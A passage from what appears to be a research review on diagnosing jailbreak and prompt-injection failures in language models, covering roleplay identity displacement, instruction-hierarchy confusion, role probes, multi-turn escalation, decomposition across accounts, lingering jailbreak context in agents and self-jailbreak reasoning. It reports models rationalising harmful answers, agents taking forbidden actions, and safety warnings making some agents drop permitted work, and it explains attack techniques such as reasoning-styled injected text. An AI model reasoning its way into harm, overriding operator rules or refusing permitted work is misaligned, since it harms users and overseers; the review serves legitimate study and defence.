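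Distance from the trained character doesn't fully explain harmful answers either. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B a role in one turn and asked a harmful question in the next. The second reply was harmful more often when the first was further from the trained character, but the correlation was moderate (0.39–0.52). The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the trained character, yet the model gave more harmful answers as the demon. Moving away from the trained character seems to make harmful answers possible, and the new character helps determine whether they occur.

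### What would show displacement

To show that an assigned character displaced the model's own identity, we need evidence that it raised compliance by making the model lose its trained character. Higher compliance alone doesn't show this, but four results together would make a strong case.

- Swapping only the character changes compliance, while the task, scenario, format and length stay the same.
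- The reading on something like the Assistant Axis falls before the harmful answer begins. A low reading averaged over the answer could be a result of writing harmful text, not a cause of it.
- Holding the reading in place restores safe answers when the prompt assigns a character, but does much less against jailbreaks that assign none, such as meaningless suffixes. If it stopped both equally well, the axis would be acting as a general push towards safety.
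- Lowering the reading on a plain harmful request, with no character in the prompt, makes the model comply.

None of these studies has all four. Qin and colleagues come close to the first, but they didn't measure activations. Lu and colleagues have evidence for part of the second and third: the reading along their axis in one turn predicted harm in the next, and keeping it from falling prevented many harmful answers. But they tested that edit on character-based jailbreaks, and they suspect that the axis partly encodes harmlessness itself, so the edit might work for that reason, whatever character the model is playing. Pushing the models away from their trained character during jailbreaks raised harmful answers only slightly, though success rates were already high. Displacement is therefore a reasonable hypothesis for some roleplay failures and has some causal evidence, but these studies don't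 establish it.

Identity override explains the professional assignments least well. Lu and colleagues found that roles such as analyst and consultant lie near the trained character, and that models given similar roles usually still describe themselves as AI systems. They also found that replies from that end of the axis very rarely led to harmful answers. Yet Chowdhury and colleagues obtained harmful answers about four times in five when they combined a professional assignment with a scenario and closing instructions. Researchers could measure the model's position on the axis under those prompts. If it stays near the trained character while the model complies, identity override is the wrong label, and the scenario and closing instructions are more likely causes.

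A tester who can't see activations can still replace the character with one who would object, and separately with neutral text of about the same length. If only the objecting character restores refusals, the model is responding to that character's values, but the original character may have contributed nothing. If the neutral text restores them too, the tester can fairly conclude that the original character contributed to the failure. If neither does, the tester should remove the scenario and the format instructions, separately and then together, since either alone may be enough to sustain the failure.

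## Testing whether the model confused whose instructions count

When a model screening CVs for a recruiter follows an instruction hidden in one of them, it may have mistaken the instruction for the recruiter's, or it may have correctly identified it as part of the CV and followed it anyway. The first failure calls for a clearer signal of where text comes from. In the second, the model already has that signal and needs training in how to act on it.

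### Where the ranking comes from

The instruction hierarchy began with an OpenAI paper, *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), which argued that models often gave an application's system prompt no more weight than text from strangers. The paper proposed that system messages should outrank user messages, which should in turn outrank the output of tools, such as the text of a web page.

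A model that ignored every lower-ranked instruction would be useless, so Wallace and colleagues distinguished instructions that are compatible with higher-ranked ones from those that conflict with them. If the system message tells the model to act as a car salesman, it should speak Spanish when a user asks, but it should not sell the user a car for a dollar. To teach the model to follow compatible instructions, the researchers split requests such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into pieces, placed the pieces in different roles, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one.

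This training made GPT-3.5 Turbo more resistant to attacks, by up to 63% on the main tests and up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of training, including jailbreaks. The researchers took the improvement on these untrained attacks as a sign that the model had internalised the ranking. But their jailbreak test put the jailbreaks in the system message, the most trusted position, so learning to rank sources would not by itself explain the resistance. The trained model also more often refused harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. It may have learned to resist text that looks like a jailbreak, whatever its source.

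The instruction hierarchy may not apply to every jailbreak. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a jailbreak as a user's attempt to override a system instruction to be safe, but a model may refuse because of its training, without such an instruction. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that jailbreaks often don't conflict with any earlier instruction. When there is no such conflict, confusion about the source can explain the failure only if the prompt imitates a more trusted source.

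### How weakly role labels bind

In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models rank system instructions above user instructions. They used conflicts simple enough for a program to check which instruction the model had followed. For example, the system message might ask for at least ten sentences and the user for fewer than five. They combined 100 writing tasks with six such pairs of instructions and ran each combination twice, swapping which instruction came from the system, for a total of 1,200 conflicts.

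The six models were from the 2024 generation and included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Given only one of the instructions, they followed it 74.8–90.8% of the time. Given both, they followed the system's instruction only 9.6–45.8% of the time on average, depending on the model. The best result was GPT-4o's 63.8%, on the simpler prompts with a system message that added that the model must always follow the system's rule.

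Geng and colleagues then compared role labels with social cues. They put both instructions in a single user message and attributed one to a CEO and the other to an intern, or used a similar contrast in expertise or popular support. Their measure leaves out replies that satisfied neither instruction:

priority ratio = (followed only the higher-ranked) / (followed only the higher-ranked + followed only the lower-ranked)

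| Model | System over user | CEO over intern | Scientific journal over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

The researchers conclude that social hierarchies, which models pick up in pretraining, influence them more than the system and user roles do. The results support a slightly different conclusion. The social tests swapped both the order of the instructions and their attribution, so a model that ignored the cue should score about 50%. Attributing an instruction to the CEO made almost no difference to Qwen-7B, and Claude sided with the intern more often than with the CEO. Both models' scores for system over user are further from 50%, but below it, because they clearly favoured the instruction in the user message. The cause could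 be the user role, the user message coming last, or the fact that it also contained the task.

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, separated these possibilities. They wrote 1,080 scenarios, each with a task and up to five instructions that no single reply could satisfy together, such as five ways of capitalising the same name. They kept each instruction's wording fixed and changed only how it reached the model. They tested 14 open models with up to 122 billion parameters, most of them both with and without a reasoning trace, for a total of 26 configurations. They used code to grade all of the almost 1.9 million replies.

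Order mattered, but its effect depended on whether the two conflicting instructions were in the same message. When they were, 72–95% of the replies that followed either instruction followed the first. When the instructions were in separate messages, only 23–63% did.

To isolate the effect of the role, the researchers put an operator's policy first, under a heading that identified it as the operator's, in either the system message or a user message. If the system role carried authority of its own, the models should have followed the policy more often when it was in the system message. In tasks about choosing a tool or a place to save a file, they followed it less often, by 6 to 49 percentage points, in all 26 configurations. The Qwen models usually followed a later line over the operator's, while the gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to follow a hierarchy, mostly followed the operator's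 when they acted at all.

### Why the reply alone doesn't show a misreading

These experiments change the prompt and record what the model does. They show which features of an instruction's delivery affect the model's behavior, but not whether the model misidentified the instruction's source. Suppose a tester swaps the system and user labels on two conflicting instructions, and the reply stays the same. The model may have identified the sources by something other than the labels and so missed the swap. Or it may have detected the swap but not used it to decide which instruction to follow. Ye and colleagues make this point about earlier studies of swapped roles, which found that output often didn't change.

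A safe reply is just as ambiguous. A model may ignore an instruction in a web page because it identifies the page as outside material, or because the instruction resembles attacks from its training. Ye and colleagues call the second case memorisation and expect it to fail when the attack is unfamiliar.

Changing only the label on an instruction may not change how the model represents its source. When a tester applies the working list of causes, unchanged compliance therefore seems to count against confusion over whose instructions count only if that representation changed.

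### Reading a role from activations

Ye and colleagues tried to measure which role a model attributes to text. They trained their probe on the same text labelled with different roles, so that it couldn't identify a role by its typical style.

They took 250 passages of ordinary web text and placed each one under five different labels: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. The probe saw only the activations for the passage, not those for the label tokens. In some models the reasoning label comes inside the assistant's turn, so the researchers added random filler to stop the probe from telling the roles apart by their distance from the start. For activations h, the probe gives each role r a probability:

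P(r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / (the sum of the same expression over all roles)

Training sets the weights w_r and the constant b_r for each role. If the weighted sum, including the constant, is 3 for reasoning and 1 for each of the other four roles, the probe assigns a probability of about 65% to the token being reasoning.

Since every passage appears under every label, the probe can't use topic or style to predict the label. It can learn only how the label changes the model's activations. If the probe then responds to the style of unfamiliar text, it can't have learned this from its training examples, so the style must be changing the activations in much the same way as the label does.

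The researchers applied the probe to a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b. With the correct labels, the model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning on average. With no labels, it scored 83%. When the researchers placed the whole conversation under the user label, the same text still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text.

The pattern held in a larger test with four models and 200 real conversations. With the correct label, text from users scored 84–99.7% as user text. With the tool label, which an agent would see on the contents of a web page, it still scored 76–88% as user text and less than 20% as tool output.

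Ye and colleagues conclude that the model's internal representations contain no boundary between roles, which goes further than the evidence. The labels still had some effect: the probe's user reading in gpt-oss-20b fell from 99.7% to 87.6% when the label changed to tool. The probe also detects labels only in the form they take in neutral text, and the model could represent the true label in another form as well. One could check this by training another probe to tell labels apart in strongly styled text. The safer conclusion is that style can dominate the signal labels normally produce.

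Position seems to affect whether the model reads text as system text, much as style affects whether it reads text as reasoning. In gpt-oss-20b, unlabelled text near the start of the input read as system text at close to 100%, while a properly labelled system prompt that began 100 tokens in read as system text at only about 5%. The researchers then used the ratio of the system reading to the user reading to predict which instruction would win in 160 of Geng and colleagues' conflicts. The AUC was 0.74, meaning that the prediction ranked a randomly chosen conflict that the user won above one that the user lost 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Prompt length alone had an AUC of 0.59.

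So misreading the role may explain some of the failures in *Control Illusion*, but position can't be the full explanation. Laddha and colleagues' operator policy came first in both roles but didn't do equally well in them, which we wouldn't expect if coming first were enough to make text count as the system's.

### Whether the misreading causes the failure

To test whether role confusion leads to compliance, Ye and colleagues inserted arguments for compliance, written in the style of the model's own reasoning, into user messages or web pages. Six OpenAI models complied with 0–4% of a standard set of harmful requests without this text and about 60% with it. Arguments that rested on an irrelevant fact worked about as well as plausible ones (60% against 63%), as one would expect if the model treated them as conclusions it had already reached.

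The researchers then had another language model rewrite the added text to keep the argument but remove the style, and success fell from 61% to 10%. This is an intervention because the researchers changed the style themselves and compared the results. In gpt-oss-20b, the average reasoning reading of the added text also fell, from 79% to 29%. Smaller edits reduced success less, to 26% when only the sentence structure changed and to 42% when a single two-word phrase was replaced.

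The intervention shows that style matters for this attack, but not that it works by changing the role reading, because a rewrite can change other things too. For example, the plainer version may look more like the jailbreaks that the model learned to refuse in training. When the researchers grouped all 626 attempts by their reasoning reading, success rose from 9% in the lowest group to 90% in the highest. This is only a correlation, and the attempts include both original and rewritten texts, so any other difference between the two would contribute to it.

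A second experiment tested ordinary prompt injection. An agent running on gpt-oss-20b had to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to send out a private file. The researchers kept the command the same but surrounded it with one of 212 short frames, some of which claimed that it came from the user. Over 1,000 trials, the attack's success rate rose from 2% when the command read least like user text to 70% when it read most like user text.

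The researchers chose the frame at random in each trial, so differences in success between frames are effects of the frames. The rise from 2% to 70% is still a correlation, because they did not set the role reading independently of the frame. A frame that makes a command look like the user's may also make it more noticeable, for instance. Ye and colleagues partly addressed this by fitting an equation that takes account of the role each frame claimed:

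log(p / (1 − p)) = −2.16 + 6.01 × (user reading) + (adjustment for the claimed role)

Here p is the chance of success, and the adjustment for a frame presented as coming from the user is 0.84. For such a frame, the equation gives a success rate of about 33% when the user reading is 0.1 and about 62% when it is 0.3. So the reading predicts success even among frames with the same claimed role. The claimed role therefore can't be the whole explanation, but other differences between frames might still explain the result.

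A more direct test would be to change the model's internal reading of the role without changing the text. None of these experiments did that, and work on related signals suggests it may be hard. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) examines activations in Llama-3.1-8B that indicate which of two conflicting instructions the model will follow. Adding one direction, an average of four probes, raised obedience to the system from 13.2% to 53.0%. But the direction that best separated the two outcomes reached only 15.6% and led to refusals and repetition, so a signal that predicts the outcome well may be a poor way to change it. In *Who is In Charge?* (2025), an edit meant to favour the system role mostly made the model follow instructions more closely, whoever gave them.

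### Finding the stage that failed

Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, looked for the failure in the model's reasoning trace instead of its activations. Their starting point is the set of instructions that the model ought to follow, which they call the active set:

active set = (all instructions in the input) − (those that conflict with a more trusted one)

A model has to find the relevant instructions, work out the active set, and write a reply that follows it. When a reply breaks the hierarchy, the researchers assign the failure to the first of these stages that went wrong:

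| Failure | What the trace and the reply contain |
|---|---|
| Instruction identification | The trace leaves out or misstates an instruction in the active set. |
| Conflict resolution | The trace contains the relevant instructions but arrives at the wrong active set, for example by ranking the user above the system or mistaking an instruction's source. |
| Response realization | The trace arrives at the right active set, but the reply violates it. |

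In one of their examples, the system message gives the model a secret access code and forbids it to include the code in any reply. The user then asks for the system's instructions as pseudocode, an informal outline of a program. The model writes in its trace that its reply must not contain the access code, but then includes the access code in the pseudocode.

In the trace, the model mentions the rule and treats it as binding despite the user's request, so it identified the rule and resolved the conflict correctly. The failure is therefore one of response realization. The same reply would have been an identification failure if the trace had never mentioned the rule, or a resolution failure if the model had decided in the trace that the user's request took precedence. Someone who saw only the reply couldn't tell which of the three had occurred.

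The researchers applied this method to Gemma-4-31B-IT, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each test began with a system instruction and ended with a user message that conflicted with it. The researchers inserted zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between the two to lengthen the conversation without changing the conflict. Each length had 541 conflicts over format and wording rules and 1,860 safety conflicts, in which users tried to extract protected text or gain access. A program checked whether each reply obeyed the system instruction. If it did not, a language model answered a few yes-or-no questions about the trace, and the researchers used the answers to identify the stage at which the model failed.

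For rules about format and wording, failures generally became more common as conversations grew longer, and the type of failure changed. With no inserted exchanges, most of Qwen's failures were in conflict resolution. In longer conversations, a growing share were identification failures, in which the system's rule was missing from the trace. Gemma had relatively few failures, but they shifted the same way.

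The safety conflicts gave different results. Gemma almost always obeyed the system instructions. Qwen failed more often, mainly in conflict resolution, so its traces usually contained the relevant instructions. Claude's failures rose modestly with length and mostly occurred in response realization, as they did with the access code. The stage at which a model usually fails therefore depends on the task and the length of the conversation.

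The stage at which models fail also depends on the type of conflict. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) applies the same three stages to conflicts between two whole tasks. Response realization was the largest category of failure in eight of the nine models, accounting for up to 97.5% of failures. The exception was Gemma4-12B-it, where 53.9% of failures were in identification. A reply counted as a success only if it matched the system's task completely. This may have added to the realization failures, since a model can choose the right task and still make a mistake carrying it out.

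The line between the first two stages is less firm than the definitions suggest. A trace that contains both instructions but misses the conflict between them has, by definition, failed at resolution, but Kariyappa and Suh counted a missed conflict as an identification failure when they converted the yes-or-no answers into stages. Some of the growth in identification failures could therefore come from traces that included the system's rule but missed that the user's request broke it. Recording only the first failed stage can also hide a later failure. The method also depends on the trace, which the researchers treat as evidence of what the model computed, not as an infallible record.

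Another of their experiments suggests that a rule can be missing from the trace even though the model could still find it. The system message told Gemma to answer only in English, and the last user message asked for French. Gemma obeyed the system message 61.7% of the time after one inserted exchange and never after eight. But when the researchers asked it directly whether the last message conflicted with a higher-ranked instruction, it almost always answered correctly, even in the longest conversations. Gemma could evidently tell the system's instruction from the user's when asked, but didn't do so reliably while answering the user. The researchers used this ability to build monitors that prevent many of the failures.

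### Whether the two accounts compete

Role confusion and the three stages mostly describe different cases. Ye and colleagues studied text that imitates a more trusted source. In Kariyappa and Suh's main tests, the conflicting instruction appears undisguised in a user message, so the model has much less to confuse. A model can violate the hierarchy without mistaking one speaker for another, for example by dropping a system rule from its trace during a long conversation or by revealing a secret code in its reply.

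The two accounts overlap at conflict resolution, which is defined to include mistaking an instruction's source. In one of Ye and colleagues' examples, an agent reads a web page with a hidden command and notes that it shouldn't upload secrets. It then accepts text on the same page that imitates its own reasoning, and uploads the file. In the three-stage scheme this looks like a resolution failure, because the agent had the right rule but made the wrong decision. Role confusion is compatible with that diagnosis and could explain what caused the failure, since the agent may have decided wrongly because it took the page's reasoning for its own.

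The trace and the probe would conflict if the trace correctly attributed the command to the web page while the probe classified it as user text. In that case, either mistaking the command for user text did not cause the model to obey, or the trace did not reliably reflect what the model computed. Neither study measured both on the same failures, although Gemma and Qwen are open models, so someone could train role probes on them.

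A tester without access to activations can still test for this confusion by changing the role label and the style separately. In the CV example, one version keeps the hidden instruction in place but rewords it so that it no longer sounds like the recruiter. Another keeps the wording but moves the CV from the user's message to a tool's output, at the same point in the conversation. If rewording stops the failure and changing the role has no effect, the model was probably judging the source by how the text sounded. If changing the role matters, the model is at least reading the label. If neither change makes a difference, the tester can ask the model, in a separate run, who wrote the instruction. If the model correctly names the applicant, it can identify the source when asked, and the more likely fault is that it doesn't use this information when deciding what to do.

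## Testing whether the model lost track of intent across turns

A model can give a harmful answer even when it correctly identifies who wrote every message. The last cause on the working list, intent lost across turns, applies when each message looks acceptable but the conversation as a whole is harmful. The hypothesis is that the model evaluates each message separately and fails to detect the harmful intent across them.

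The model receives the earlier messages along with the latest one, so if it misses the intent, it failed to combine evidence that was already in its input.

### Whether the model could have known

This is true only if the whole attempt takes place in one conversation. If someone splits a harmful task into eight harmless-looking questions and sends each from a different account, or to a different company's model, no model receives more than one question in a conversation or could have inferred the purpose. The cause lies in the wider system, and training a model to infer intent better wouldn't help.

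A company could try to catch such attacks by monitoring requests together. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, tested ten policies for doing this when nothing links the attacker's accounts. The policies were allowed to deny only a small share of requests, such as 0.5% of unrelated traffic, and all ten either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded these limits. On kinds of task the defences had not seen before, at least 99% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt.

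*TwinGate* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. It describes a defence that finds split-up tasks in traffic the company can't trace to individual users, and reports that it does much better than earlier defences. The two results may not conflict, since a defence can beat earlier ones and still miss most attacks under a strict limit on denials. The problem is easier when all the requests come from one account, because the company can group them. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) evaluates defences that group requests by account.

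Some applications shorten long conversations, and the first turn may be missing from the model's input by the eighth, so a tester should start by checking exactly what text the model received.

### What changes inside the model as a conversation escalates

*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) studies conversations that begin with harmless questions and move towards a harmful aim in small steps. It compares Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a version that has circuit breakers, which is extra training that disrupts the model's activations when it starts to produce harmful text. Earlier work had found that circuit breakers cut the average success rate of various single-message attacks to 3.8%. Automated attacks that escalated over several turns still succeeded in 54.2% of attempts against the version with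 circuit breakers, compared with 64.2% against the original model.

The researchers distrusted the automatic grader behind those two figures, so they wrote five successful conversations by hand and studied them closely. They took the final harmful reply from each, kept its words fixed, and varied how much of the conversation came before it. A probe then labelled every token of the reply as harmful or benign:

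harmful share(k) = (reply tokens labelled harmful when the last k exchanges are present) / (all reply tokens)

With k = 1, the model sees only the last message and the reply. The probe was trained on activations from 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless exchanges, and it correctly labelled over 99% of new tokens from such exchanges.

In both models, the harmful share tended to fall as k rose. With the whole conversation present, the probe labelled most of the reply benign. Ideally the harmful share would rise with k, because the earlier turns are evidence of where the conversation was heading. The researchers suggest that no single message contains an openly harmful request, so the model stays in a benign state throughout and nothing triggers a refusal.

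The probe's results leave some doubt about this because it was trained only on single exchanges. The largest drop usually came between k = 1 and k = 2, where the input stops resembling its training examples, so the probe might label a reply benign just because unfamiliar text precedes it. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may have learned some difference other than harmfulness. One could test this by putting a long harmless conversation before an openly harmful request and its answer. If the harmful share stays high, the gradual escalation matters, not just the length of the history.

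The researchers also didn't edit the model's benign reading to see whether refusals came back, so the experiment doesn't show that this reading caused the model to comply.

### Whether the division into turns matters

The working list's test for this cause is to put the whole conversation into one message. A tester can do this in two ways, which test different things. Pasting in the transcript word for word removes the turns but leaves the intent as hard to infer as before. The tester can instead write a summary that states the aim openly, so the model doesn't have to infer it.

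Bullwinkel and colleagues tried something close to both. When they passed the conversation up to the last question as a single user message, the harmful share was nearly identical and the jailbreak generally still worked. *M2S* (2025) likewise reports that multi-turn jailbreaks can still work after being converted to a single prompt. But when Bullwinkel and colleagues replaced the history with a direct statement of the aim, the harmful share rose considerably. The models also refuse direct requests with these aims.

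For these five conversations, "lost across turns" is slightly misleading, because the models did no better when the request came in a single message. They seem to have failed to infer an aim that the user never stated, and spreading the request over several messages was just one way of leaving it unstated.

The comparison with the direct request is imperfect because a direct request for a full set of instructions may go beyond what the conversation obtained, and a model could refuse it for that reason alone. The summary should request only as much as the final reply contained.

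*Useless but Safe?* (2026) uses a more complete design for the reverse problem, in which a harmless request looks harmful until the user explains it. It tests models under four conditions: the request alone, the request with the full explanation in one message, a conversation in which the user gradually explains, and a conversation in which the user only objects or makes small talk. Comparing the last two separates the effect of the explanation from the effect of having a conversation. The same four conditions would work for harmful intent.

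### Measuring whether the model inferred the intent

A few studies from 2026 measure a model's grasp of intent separately from its response, but none of the three below tests harmful intent that emerges over a conversation.

*They Infer What You Meant* (2026) concerns everyday intentions, such as what someone wants when their message doesn't say it. A probe could read the sender's intent from the activations of all six models tested, even when the models had to infer it from context. Yet three of the six didn't act on it by default. Within a model, the intent became readable several layers before it affected the output.

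*Safety for Whom?* (2026) deals with harmful requests to assistants that see what the user sees. It scores both whether a model understands the harm and whether it refuses. Models refused 50.2% of the requests whose harm they understood and 24.4% of the rest. One model correctly identified a plan to record someone secretly and its effect on that person's privacy, then suggested where to hide the camera.

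Models can also misjudge which of the user's wishes still apply. The benchmark in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) uses harmless tasks in which the user proposes a change and then rejects it, or replaces one requirement with another. Models often act as if the rejected or outdated request still applied. In an escalating conversation, an innocent purpose from the first turn might similarly keep shaping the model's answers after the questions have moved away from it, but the benchmark doesn't test this.

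A tester who can't read activations can copy the conversation at each turn and ask the model, in the copy, what the user seems to be trying to obtain. If the model names the harmful aim from turn five onwards but still complies at turn eight, it can infer the intent when asked, so "harm recognised but not acted on" is probably the better label. If it can't name the aim even at turn eight, that is evidence that it failed to infer the intent. The question may prompt the model to look for a hidden purpose, so a correct answer doesn't prove it had inferred the aim while replying to the user.

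### Other reasons for failing at turn eight

By the eighth turn, a conversation has changed in several ways unrelated to hidden intent, and any of them might explain the failure.

| Rival explanation | Control | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The original instructions are now far back in the text. | Replace the earlier turns with harmless filler of the same length, and make the last request understandable without them. | The model still complies about as often. |
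| The model is staying consistent with its earlier replies. | Keep the user's messages but replace the model's replies with neutral ones. | Compliance falls. |
| The model has drifted from its trained character. | Measure its position at each turn, then hold it near the trained character. | The position shifts before the failure, and holding it in place restores refusals. |
| The user has had more attempts. | Make an equal number of single-message attempts. | At least one succeeds about as often. |

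**Distance.** Adding filler is the most direct way to test distance, and Kariyappa and Suh found that it made models break rules about format and wording more often. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, tested distance less directly, using jailbreak conversations that begin by giving the model a role and a softened version of the harmful request. They kept the final message fixed and changed the history before it. Shuffling the earlier parts substantially reduced compliance without changing the amount of text, so distance can't be the whole explanation. Keeping only the last two parts also led to less compliance than keeping only the last one, although it left more text in between.

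The evidence is mixed on whether the model fails because it tries to stay consistent with its own earlier replies. Bullwinkel and colleagues hid those replies while the model processed the final one. The harmful share rose in some conversations, as it should if the earlier replies had made the final one look benign, but changed much less in others. Their single-message version also counts against the consistency explanation, because it worked without any labels showing that the model had written the earlier replies.

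Li and colleagues inserted a refusal into the conversation history, and compliance fell wherever they put it. This could mean that the model keeps its later replies consistent with the refusal. But a refusal also signals that the subject is harmful, which may be enough to lower compliance. Inserting a neutral reply in the same place would help separate the two explanations.

*History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) varied the history more systematically. It gave 17 models 100 scenarios, each with three past actions and a choice of two safe and two unsafe next steps. When all three past actions were harmful, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never chose an unsafe step under neutral instructions. When one added sentence told them to stay consistent with the history, they chose an unsafe step 91–98% of the time. The sentence alone did not cause this, because no model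 chose an unsafe step more than 8% of the time when the sentence was paired with a safe history.

The number of past actions was always three, so length can't explain the difference. When one of them was harmful, GPT-5.5 chose an unsafe step at most 3% of the time, and when two were harmful, it did so 76% of the time. However, the past actions were described in the user's message, and the model was instructed to be consistent with them. The experiment therefore shows that models will follow an instruction to continue a harmful course, but not that they stay consistent with their own harmful replies in an ordinary conversation. For the four models above, a harmful history without that instruction had no visible effect.

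**Drift in character.** If the model's character drifts gradually, it should change steadily from turn to turn. Li and colleagues tracked a related quantity in Llama-3-8B, the strength of its activations along the refusal direction. It was 2.35 for the plain harmful request, 0.13 after the first turn of the jailbreak, 0.08 after the second and about −0.01 after the third. About 94% of the fall came in the first turn, when the model received its role and the softened request. Li and colleagues describe a steady drift away from refusal, but this looks more like the effect of the opening prompt than of a long conversation. The refusal direction doesn't measure character, though, so tracking something like Lu and colleagues' Assistant Axis over the same turns would be a better test.

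Many multi-turn methods retry a failed message or start again, and these repeated attempts raise the chance of success for the reasons given earlier. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods with their usual allowance of up to 50 interactions and with a limit of ten interactions, few retries and no restarts. Under the limit, one method's success rate fell by as much as 35.9 percentage points. The success rate of gradual escalation, the kind of method Bullwinkel and colleagues studied, changed by between −3.2 and +5.0 points depending on the model, so extra retries explain little of its success. The limited version still allows several messages, so this test doesn't compare multi-turn methods with single-message attempts.

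*MultiBreak* (2026) makes that comparison with one attempt each and finds that conversations succeed more often than single prompts with the same harmful aims. But the single prompts came from a different method and may just have been weaker attacks.

Li and colleagues come closer to the right control. They removed the history from their own method, leaving repeated single messages, and the failure rate of Llama-3-8B fell by 25.5%. The full method had succeeded on 94% of requests, so it must still have succeeded on roughly 70% without any history. Most of the effect apparently came from the role, the softened wording and the repeated attempts, although Li and colleagues conclude that the failures fundamentally depend on accumulated history.

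### When a jailbreak stays in an agent's context

An agent that uses tools may keep working long after an adversarial prompt has entered its context. In *Jailbreak Context Lingers*, Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026) studied whether the prompt affects the agent's later actions and whether a safety warning can correct any such effect.

The researchers built 192 workplace tasks and gave them to eight open models. In one, a clerk prepares a report on aircraft defects, and the user also asks for a record change that the system message forbids. Each task had a harmless version in which the extra request was permitted. The researchers stopped the agent just before it acted, then continued from that point with the jailbreak text either kept or replaced by neutral text of similar length. They also added either a neutral reminder to review the remaining work or a warning to check for harm and stay within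 the task's permissions.

The table gives two of the outcomes, calculated from the counts that Wang and colleagues report. "Unsafe both times" means the agent took the forbidden action both after the reminder and after the warning. "Harmless task lost" means it completed the permitted work after the reminder but not after the warning.

| Agent | Unsafe both times, jailbreak kept | Unsafe both times, jailbreak replaced | Harmless task lost, jailbreak kept | Harmless task lost, jailbreak replaced |
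|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 81.6% | 89.7% | 3.5% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 22.6% | 35.3% | 13.9% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.3% | 4.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.8% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 16.9% | 6.0% | 6.3% | 15.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 14.2% | 17.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 3.2% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 13.2% | 1.8% | 12.0% | 14.2% |

Jailbreak text seems to have the expected lasting effect on Gemma-3-12B and Mistral-Small-24B, which kept behaving unsafely after the warning far more often when the text was still present. The other six agents did so at least as often without the text. Qwen3-14B usually took the forbidden action with or without it, so an earlier jailbreak can't be the main reason. These agents' failures are closer to disobeying a more trusted instruction than to missing a hidden intent, because the extra request is stated openly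 and the system message contains the rule against it.

In the four Qwen agents, by contrast, the warning was more likely to stop them from finishing harmless work when the jailbreak text was present. Perhaps the strange text made the warning seem more relevant, though the study doesn't test that explanation.

Wang and colleagues also measured the warning's effect inside the models. They copied the last token's activations from the run with the warning into the run with the reminder, one layer at a time, and measured how much the prediction of the next token changed. The effect was largest near the final layers in every agent, which is partly expected because changes there affect the output more directly. In seven of the eight agents, the effect at its peak layer was smaller when the jailbreak text was present, although in Llama the difference could be due to chance. The text therefore often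 seems to weaken the model's internal response to a warning, but only two of these seven agents also persisted in unsafe behaviour more often.

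## Labelling failures by reading transcripts and reasoning

Most of the tests described so far involve rerunning a model with something changed, which is practical for one failure but slow for ten thousand. To attribute causes at that scale, researchers usually have a person or a language model read each failed conversation and pick a label from a list of causes, then report how often each label came up. Kariyappa and Suh located failures in instruction conflicts this way.

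A label assigned by reading a transcript is an inference from what the model wrote. It can be wrong because the reader misread the text, or because the text doesn't reveal why the model acted as it did. A second reader can catch a misreading, but will probably repeat an error caused by what the text leaves out.

### Traces that mention the risk

*When Models Outthink Their Safety* (October 2025) describes self-jailbreak, in which a reasoning model identifies a request as harmful but then generates a justification for answering it and does so.

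The researchers took 2,000 harmful prompts from the jailbreak collection WildJailbreak and divided the reasoning trace for each into three stages. In risk awareness, the model notes whether the request could be harmful. In risk analysis, it considers how serious the harm is and what the user probably wants. In response strategy, it decides what to do. In one example, the model recognised that a request about making a bomb was dangerous, speculated that the user could be a student, and decided to answer.

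The language model Llama Guard classified each final answer as safe or unsafe, and another, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judged whether the first stage of the trace named a risk. An unsafe answer counted as harm misidentification if that stage named no risk, and as self-jailbreak if it named one. By this measure, self-jailbreak accounted for 93.7% of DeepSeek-R1's safety failures, and it was the more common type in every model tested.

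The researchers also sorted self-jailbreaks by how the model justified its answer. In 57% of DeepSeek-R1's self-jailbreaks, its reasoning treated adding a warning as enough to justify answering. In another 41%, the reasoning reinterpreted the request as innocent, and in the remaining 2% it became confused by the prompt's logic.

Gemini 3 Pro reviewed the division into stages for 2,000 samples and judged it correct in 90.4% of them. Two human experts reviewed 200 samples and also judged it correct in more than 90%. The experts' own labels for self-jailbreak had correlations of 0.83 and 0.85 with the automatic ones. Correlation is an odd choice here because it is meant for quantities, and the types of self-jailbreak have no natural order. The result therefore depends on which number is assigned to each type.

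The larger problem is that all these checks compare a label with a trace. They are good evidence that the traces mention the risk, but they can't show that the reasoning after that mention produced the harmful answer.

In a more directly relevant experiment from the same paper, the researchers had the Qwen3 models respond to 2,000 harmful prompts both with and without a reasoning trace.
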